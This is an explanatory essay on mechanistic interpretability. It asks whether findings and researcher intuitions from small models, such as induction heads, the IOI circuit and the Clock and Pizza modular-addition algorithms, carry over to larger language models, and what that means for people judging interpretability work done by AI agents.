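# Whether interpretability intuitions from small and current models hold for larger models

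## What interpretability researchers learn from today's models, and why it may matter later

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the computation a network performs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

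Many of the best-known interpretability findings come from toy or small models, while the models people most want to understand are far larger. Researchers who spend years on small models develop intuitions about what the inside of a network tends to look like and how their methods tend to produce misleading results. It is an open question whether those intuitions stay reliable for much larger and more capable systems. The question has become practical now that AI systems have begun to do interpretability research themselves.

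### Activations, attention heads and features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it holds a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones, then brings over a mixture of what those positions hold in those proportions. When most of the weight falls on one position, researchers say that the head attends to it. MLPs transform the list at each position separately.

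Both kinds of component add to the list rather than overwriting it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the activations at any layer therefore equal the token's initial encoding plus everything that earlier components have written. This running total is the residual stream, and because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what a particular head contributed to it.

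A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Given the token "dog", a model may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, each $\phi$ is the direction of one feature, and each $\alpha$ is the strength of that feature on the present input. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

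Many neurons, meaning single entries in the list, respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature, which makes them harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but left unclear how much of the result carries over to real ones.

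*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It represents three features in two dimensions as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activations point along its arrow, with negative values replaced by zero. If only the first feature is on, with strength $t$, the raw readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and replacing the negatives with zero gives the correct value for all three features. If two features are on at equal strength, each reads at half its true value. If all three are on equally, the arrows cancel and the activations look the same as when nothing is on. The packing works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once.

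Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this packing. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and $z$ lists how strongly it uses each dictionary entry. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, usually as a multiple of the number of dimensions: with 768 dimensions and a multiple of 16, the dictionary has 12,288 entries. Dictionary size is a separate quantity from the size of the model under study, and one can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same model. The entries come without names. To label one, a person or another language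 model typically reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

### Two circuits, worked on one sentence each

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that suffices to reproduce its behaviour on one task. The best-known circuit needs only two attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model should continue with "sat". At the first "sat", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against those records, attends to "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The same rule applies to any tokens A and B. If B followed A earlier in the text,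 the induction head predicts B when A appears again.

Reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head there by its behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that following token's probability. Since the tokens are random, a memorised phrase cannot produce the same effect.

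The second example is indirect object identification, or the IOI task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One way to solve the task is to list the names so far (John, Mary, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that correspond to these steps.

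At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads contribute the same signal by attending to the word just after the first "John", so the circuit from the first example is part of this larger one, with a somewhat different role. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) read this signal and direct the name mover heads away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers, which also work at the final word, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Including some supporting groups, the whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

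The IOI task has stayed in use partly for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because experimenters can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way. GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models when Wang and colleagues studied it. They defended the choice by comparing it to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species yields discoveries that hold well beyond it. Olsson and colleagues likewise say their ultimate aim is to reverse-engineer frontier models, which have hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of parameters.

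### Changing the inside and watching the output

Seeing where a head attends does not show that the output depends on it. For that, researchers intervene.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what behaviour is lost. The crude form sets a head's output to zero, which can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, since later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average still shows that the head is passing on a name, but not which one. When they did this to every head outside their circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the right name and the wrong one.

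They were also surprised that ablating all the name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A component may therefore be responsible for most of a behavior in the intact model even if ablating it has little effect.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. For example, researchers can run the model on the sentence about John and Mary, but substitute the output that one S-inhibition head produced on a version ending "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information about which name to avoid. If the prediction doesn't change, either the head carries no such information or another part of the model compensates for the substitution. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards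 from the output using path patching, a refinement that makes the substitution only along chosen routes through the network.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. They warn that finding such a direction does not mean it is the only way the model represents refusal.

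### What an intuition is

Experienced interpretability researchers form expectations about a new case before they have much evidence from it, including expectations about mechanisms. For example, in GPT-2 small, the three main name-mover heads are in the tenth and eleventh of the twelve layers, and the S-inhibition heads that direct them are in the eighth and ninth. This order makes sense because a head cannot reliably copy the right name until earlier heads have marked the wrong one. A researcher who knows this will expect to find name-copying heads late in other networks too. If a result puts them in the second layer, she will look for a mistake in the experiment before she believes it.

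Other intuitions are about methods. The standard example is to distrust a feature label based only on the examples that activate the feature most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events, or perhaps just opened with a date. In a corpus of novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each label would have looked well founded to someone who had seen only one of the three collections.

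As a control, the study also tested random directions, which nobody had reason to think meant anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sets of sentences drawn at random. A researcher who knows this result will check whether a new label holds on a second dataset, and whether a random direction would get an equally good label. She will also remember that top examples are only correlational evidence, a point that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes about the method in general.

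A related habit is noticing when a claim goes beyond its evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the feature. A claim near the top is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. An experienced reader may sense that a paper has moved from the lowest level to the highest well before she can identify the paragraph where it happened.

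Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that over-reliance on intuition had already produced illusory progress and misleading conclusions in the field. They would still use intuition as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

### Why the question arises now, and the argument at issue

Until recently, the people who judged interpretability results could usually have run the experiments themselves, but that is changing as AI agents take on more of the research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system on Claude Opus 4.1 that forms hypotheses about what an attention head does, patches activations to test them, and writes up a conclusion. It made 6,382 tool calls across their evaluation. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that draws on a library of 32 interpretability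 methods and has a component for checking its own results, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compares how well AI agents do research with SAEs. People still have to decide which of the resulting claims to believe, and those claims may be about models much larger than any they learned interpretability on.

One answer is that their training will serve them well. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

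1. The same mechanisms recur across model sizes. If a two-layer model has induction heads, much larger models have them too, and the same goes for a good share of other circuits and features. The field's name for the general hypothesis that different models learn the same features and circuits is universality. Where it fails, as Rai and colleagues point out, each new model needs a great deal of independent work.

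2. The tools report them in the same form at every size. A mechanism could persist while its appearance changes. An SAE might show one feature in a small model and a dozen fragments of it in a large one, or an ablation that breaks a task in the small model might do nothing in a model with more backup heads. Researchers learn from what their tools display, so the display has to stay recognisable as well as the mechanism behind it.

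3. The recurrence continues in systems far stronger than any studied. Observations stop at the largest model that anyone has opened up, and everything beyond that is extrapolation. It has to reach systems that surpass people at the task in question and might solve it by means for which people have no concept.

4. Researchers' intuitions track these regularities. The regularities could be real and researchers could still have absorbed something else, such as the quirks of GPT-2 small or the kind of result that makes a tidy paper.

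5. Such intuitions improve the judging of AI-produced work beyond what explicit tests give. Anyone can rerun a label on a second dataset or compare it with a random direction, and an AI system can do both without supervision. If a list of such tests catches every error that an experienced reviewer would have caught, her intuition may be perfectly accurate and still add nothing.

The conclusion is that interpretability practice on present models prepares people to judge interpretability work done by AI.

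Intuitions about mechanisms and intuitions about methods depend on these premises to different degrees. The expectation that name-copying heads sit late in the network depends on that circuit recurring, and it misleads researchers if a stronger model handles names in some other way. Distrust of labels drawn from top activations can stay justified even if no circuit recurs, as long as the labelling method keeps failing in the way Bolukbasi and colleagues documented and the same controls keep exposing the failure. The argument could therefore hold for what researchers know about their methods even if it fails for what they expect to find inside the model.

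## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Whether the argument's first premise holds, that the same mechanisms recur across model sizes, depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Two networks can produce identical outputs for every input but compute them differently, and computations that differ in detail can still use the same overall algorithm. The universality hypothesis can therefore be true under one definition of "same" and false under another.

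### Where the hypothesis came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image-classification network on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting values, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to a large set of images, then found the unit in another copy whose responses correlated best with it. In the first layer, the best match had a correlation close to 1 for some units but only about 0.3 for others.

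They suggested that some units matched poorly because one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five. Both networks would then represent the same range of faces, but no one-to-one pairing could match every unit. More generally, they found that groups of units in different networks covered the same small subspaces, while the individual directions inside those subspaces differed. So even in this early study, how well two networks matched depended on whether one compared single units or groups.

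In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues applied the idea to circuits in an essay called *Zoom In*. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) summarises the essay as showing that many image models have curve detectors in their early layers, implemented by analogous circuits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes the essay's view that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features in something like a periodic table. In its view, if universality was mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

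Chughtai and colleagues add that if universality fails, the field should move towards automated techniques that can interpret the important models directly. This complicates the argument about reviewers, because the field would then rely most on automated interpretability when experience with small models helps human reviewers least. Trott considers whether automation would make the question of generalisation unnecessary, since a tool could map each new model from scratch. He thinks people would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of the maps.

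### Four claims and four kinds of variation

"Universality" conflates at least four claims. Two models may have the same features; for example, both may represent that a name has already occurred. They may have the same circuit, meaning the same kinds of components connected in the same way. They may run the same algorithm, which is a sequence of steps that different components could carry out. Or they may run different algorithms from one family that a single description covers.

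Some of these claims can be true of two models while others are false. On the IOI task, two models might both rule out the repeated name, one with attention heads and the other with MLPs. They would then share an algorithm but not a circuit. Two models could also both represent the repeated name but use that information for different purposes, in which case they would share a feature and little else.

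A claim that a mechanism is universal should also state which differences between models it covers. Trott defines a particular model by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data, and a mechanism may survive a change in one of these but not in another. Size is part of the architecture, but it is treated separately here because the argument is about size. The evidence from *Convergent Learning* covers only changes in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. Agreement across seeds should be the minimum requirement, because if two models that differ only in their seed do not share a mechanism, there is little reason to expect it in a model a thousand times larger.

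### Trott's five axes

It is not obvious what "the same head" means, even in two copies of a model that differ only by random seed, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 1 of layer 3 in one copy has no reason to do the same job as head 1 of layer 3 in the other. Trott borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across brains by what the cells do, when they develop and what they connect to. He proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond.

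Functional correspondence means the components do the same job. Developmental correspondence means they appear at a similar point in training. Positional correspondence concerns the layer, measured either absolutely (layer 3) or relative to the model's depth (halfway up). Relational correspondence concerns how a component works with others, and configurational correspondence concerns whether it occupies a characteristic region or shape in the space of weights or activations. Induction heads correspond across models on several of these axes. Researchers have found heads that meet the functional definition in models of various sizes. These heads emerge at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition they work with a previous-token head. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis two components must share to count as implementing the same thing, while the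 others add confidence and detail.

He tried the scheme on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which he calls 1-back heads. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models that its developers built in several sizes with one training recipe and released for research. He used the versions with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each. At 16 points in training he gave each model sentences from a collection of English stories and computed, for every head $h$,

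$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention that the head pays from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that always looked one token back would score 1.

Strong 1-back attention appeared at a similar point in training in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve, with the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all models and seeds. In larger models, the heads with this pattern developed somewhat earlier, and their highest score rose faster and peaked higher. The layer where the heads formed was less consistent. It was sometimes layer 3 and sometimes layer 4 among seeds of the smallest model, and there was only weak evidence across sizes that the heads tend to form in the middle layers. *Start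 Making Sense(s)* (2025) also found similar timing in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, for heads that may help to resolve ambiguous words.

Trott also correlated the training curves of each pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.99 for two seeds of one size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at the same step will correlate highly. More importantly, as Trott acknowledges, he measured where heads attend but did not intervene on them, so the experiment does not test the functional axis. He also deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple and useful behaviour, one family of models and identical training data. His largest model has only about 30 times as many parameters as his smallest.

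### The Clock: addition by turning

To find out whether two networks share an algorithm, a researcher needs to know the algorithm in full, which is rarely possible for a language model. Much of the debate has therefore focused on tiny networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, written $8+6=2 \pmod{12}$. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a network can compute such sums.

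The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, places each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number. On an ordinary clock face, $p=12$ and $k=1$, so the numbers are 30 degrees apart. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, the angle of the number 2.

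A network holds coordinates rather than angles. It encodes $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ in the same way, and to add the angles it has to multiply the coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

For 8 and 6 the two points are $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the formulas give $(0.5, 0.87)$, the point at 60 degrees. The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, by comparing this point with the position of $c$ on the circle:

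$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The candidate with the highest logit is the answer. In the example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores $-1$. The lead over the neighbours is small. Networks typically widen it by adding up the logits from several circles with different values of $k$, since a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

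### The Pizza: addition by averaging

The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide because a head multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with constant attention, which can only combine the two encodings in fixed, equal proportions. That network learned modular addition perfectly too, using what they call the Pizza algorithm.

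It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 8 and 6 is $(-0.75, -0.43)$, which is in the direction of 210 degrees from the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which have the same sum on a clock face, is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the answer 2 have midpoints on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore add by finding which line the midpoint is nearest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

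Two things remain to be fixed. The line runs at half the angle of the answer, and its two ends have to count as the same. Absolute values take care of both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. If the midpoint is $(x,y)$, the network can compute

$$|x|-|y| \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

$$\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin w(a+b)$$

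For 8 and 6 these come to 0.32 and 0.61, a point at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is again 2. Absolute values are cheap for an MLP whose neurons replace negative values with zero: one neuron handles $x$, another handles $-x$, and their sum is $|x|$. Comparing the result with each candidate as before gives

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the Clock's logit with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The factor is a weakness of the algorithm because it is zero when the inputs lie opposite each other, with their midpoint at the centre of the circle. This happens for both 8 and 2 and 7 and 1, so the algorithm cannot distinguish these pairs using one circle, even though the answers are 10 and 8.

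Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, where no two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on a circle but some come close. When they cut the constant-attention network's encodings down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer, which they identified as a Clock, scored 100% with three circles. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

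### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a setting that ranged from constant attention (low) to ordinary attention (high). Networks with a low setting learned the Pizza and those with a high setting learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. The change came at a higher setting in wider networks. Their explanation is that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. At an intermediate setting, a narrow network therefore tends to learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza, although the task and training data are the same. This is a small but direct counterexample to the argument about size, because it shows that making a model bigger can change its algorithm without changing its answers.

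Many of the networks also fit neither of the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had encodings that passed the study's test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The rest had lines, three-dimensional curves or other shapes, most of which nobody has explained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Part of the disagreement may come from the strict threshold Zhong and colleagues used, which only nearly perfect circles pass. Still, a reader who knew only the headline results would expect circles in deeper networks more often than Zhong and colleagues found them.

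### Group composition: one family, arbitrary members

Modular addition is one case of a wider class of tasks in which a network learns to combine elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be done in succession and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the task as completing a multiplication table. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession. It trains on a random 40% of the pairs. The test contains only new pairs, but every rearrangement in them also appears in the training data.

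Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve every such task in one way. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to composing two elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

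where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ has the same effect as $a$ and $b$ together, because $c^{-1}$ then undoes exactly what they have done. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score works out as $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the Clock's logit doubled. The Clock is then a special case.

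A group usually has several basic representations, and a network can use any set of them that is enough to identify the answer. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest representation assigns each rearrangement $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. This is easy to learn but rules out only half the possible answers. Another representation uses four-by-four matrices and identifies the answer completely. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and found that their account fitted all of them. But when they trained 50 copies of one network on the five-object task, the copies differed in which representations they learned and in how many. The researchers had expected networks to favor simpler representations, but found only a loose tendency to do so.

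They conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. A researcher who knows the family of possible mechanisms still has to examine a particular network to learn which of them it uses.

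Researchers even disagree about which family it is. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and arrived at a different algorithm. They found neurons whose inputs took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole block of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that put object 1 in place 5. A neuron adds one value for $a$ and one for $b$, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the block. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums, as in the Pizza. With 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify every rearrangement of five objects.

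Both teams intervened on their networks to check their accounts. In Chughtai and colleagues' main example, removing the products of the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from about two millionths to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. So two rival descriptions can both pass serious causal tests. Stander and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in a setting this simple and well understood.

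### The attempt to reunite them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one replace a modular sum with several smaller ones. Since 12 is 3 times 4, one can work out $8+6$ modulo 12 by finding the sum's remainder on division by 3, which is 2, and on division by 4, which is also 2. The first remainder narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer must be 2, the only number in both sets.

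A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, and for these the networks seem to use a looser method. Each neuron responds to its inputs in a wave along one of the circles, so it is active when the answer lies on a certain arc. The numbers on that arc are consecutive if $k$ is 1 and scattered through the range for other values of $k$. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A neuron's activity indicates that the answer is probably in its set, and the sets from several circles overlap most on the right answer.

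The account makes testable predictions. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. They then trained networks with moduli spread over several orders of magnitude, and the number of circles grew roughly logarithmically in MLPs, Clocks and Pizzas. With the composite modulus 66, networks tended to learn circles that yield exact cosets. The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trained encodings, which learn nearly every possible circle, a number equal to about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. They also did not test groups between the extremes of modular addition and rearrangements, so the extension to all groups remains a conjecture.

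Several of the same researchers soon went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined what reaches the first MLP neurons in each. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation within the cluster of neurons they examined lay in two dimensions and formed the Pizza's disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in the two kinds of transformer also responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of inputs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

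That may be too strong, because much of the original case for two algorithms rested on the outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the correct answer's logit is of the difference between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for their Pizza and 0.85 for their Clock. Two networks can share a shape at an intermediate stage and still use it differently. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know about the difference at the output.

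### How much a shared description predicts

The history of modular addition suggests a trade-off, in which more abstract descriptions fit more networks and say less about each.

| Description | Where it held | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A Pizza with particular circles | One trained network | Which sums fail when a given circle is all that remains |
| A Pizza | Transformers with weak attention and circular encodings | Less confidence when the inputs lie nearly opposite each other |
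| An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | MLPs and transformers of one to four layers | Wave-like neurons, and a number of circles that grows with the logarithm of the modulus |

The most general description, "the network adds correctly", fits every network that solves the task and predicts nothing about how it works inside. More general descriptions tend to be less exact, but not always. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the disc, their description is both more general and more exact than the two it replaces, since they can write the shape as an equation. Trott's 1,000 training steps are another specific finding that recurs. General descriptions can also be wrong. The matrix account of group composition was very general, and Stander and colleagues reject it for the case it was built on.

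A reviewer needs to understand mechanisms at the level where the plausible alternatives make different predictions. Suppose an AI agent reports that a network adds by the Clock algorithm, and shows as evidence that the numbers lie on circles and that ablating the circles destroys accuracy. A reviewer who has heard only of the Clock will probably accept this. One who knows only that networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem has no grounds to object, because the report is compatible with that too. A reviewer who knows the Pizza algorithm will notice that both pieces of evidence fit it equally well, and will ask how the logits change with the difference between the inputs.

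Her advantage is a list of rival explanations, which is only as complete as the research behind it. The list did not include the Pizza algorithm before 2023, even though many networks of this kind had presumably learned it. It is likely to have gaps she cannot see for tasks that nobody has fully reverse-engineered, which include nearly everything a large language model does.

Trott's axes also help her decide which of her expectations to trust. Timing was the most regular property in his experiment, but checking it requires copies of the model saved during training, which most developers do not release. Position was less regular. The expectation that name-copying heads sit late in the network is positional, although the reason for it, that they depend on earlier heads, is relational. If an agent reported a name-copying head in the second layer of a hundred-layer model, the depth alone would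 be a weak reason to reject the result. It would be better to check whether anything in the first layer marks the repeated name.

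## Whether circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones

Researchers could almost completely describe the networks that learned modular addition. They can describe language models only partially, so they choose a task, find the components that matter for it, and check whether similar components perform similar functions in another model. For circuits, most of the evidence on premise 1 comes from these comparisons.

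### Early evidence: induction heads and a 70-billion-parameter model

The case that circuits recur in larger models started with induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues found in language models of every size they studied. Because almost all text contains repetition, an induction head is as useful in a large model as in a small one. This makes induction heads a favourable example, and they may be poor evidence that circuits with one narrow purpose also recur.

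In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the standard methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model outputs the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer's text. Activation patching, attention patterns and a measure of how much each component adds to the correct letter's logit all worked at this size, and identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer. In an informal summary, the researchers wrote that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, although the engineering was painful.

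The researchers had less success explaining what the heads compute. Some heads, called "correct letter" heads, seemed to represent an item's place in a list, so that a head would look for, say, the third option. A full explanation should still hold when arbitrary labels replace A, B, C and D, but this one only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour on a wider set of questions that included randomised labels. At 70 billion parameters, researchers could still locate the important components but could only partly explain what they do. Because this is a case study of one model, it is better evidence about whether the methods work at that size than about whether a small model's circuit recurs there.

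### The same tasks in Pythia models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) directly compared circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They looked for circuits at checkpoints throughout each model's training on 300 billion tokens, using the IOI task and three others. In those three, the model had to use the right pronoun for a person named earlier, complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, or continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

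To find a circuit, the researchers estimated, for each connection between two components, how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried activations from a corrupted sentence, such as the one ending "Mary gave a drink to". They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried corrupted activations. The estimate uses gradients and takes little enough compute to repeat at many checkpoints. Patching each connection separately would be more accurate but far too slow.

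All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks and learned them after similar amounts of training. The heads involved also appeared after similar amounts of training. Most models' induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens, in line with what Olsson and colleagues had reported. Name movers appeared between two and eight billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the IOI task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster, and on the IOI task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

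The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that function late in training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance stayed level throughout, so other heads must have compensated.

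To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the IOI circuit at the end of training and gave each of its three steps a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads of the expected type}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could act at that step}}$$

For the middle step, for example, the score divides the effect that the S-inhibition heads have on the answer through the name movers by the effect of all the heads that feed into the name movers. The scores held steady once the circuit had formed, even while heads were changing roles. They were generally above 50% in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the last step, where heads write the answer. Pythia-70M does not learn the task, so it has no score.

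These scores are good evidence that the familiar steps produce much of the effect at every size, but weaker evidence that no other mechanism contributes. At a score of 50%, heads that fit none of the expected types account for half the effect. An unfamiliar mechanism running alongside the known one would show up only as a lower score.

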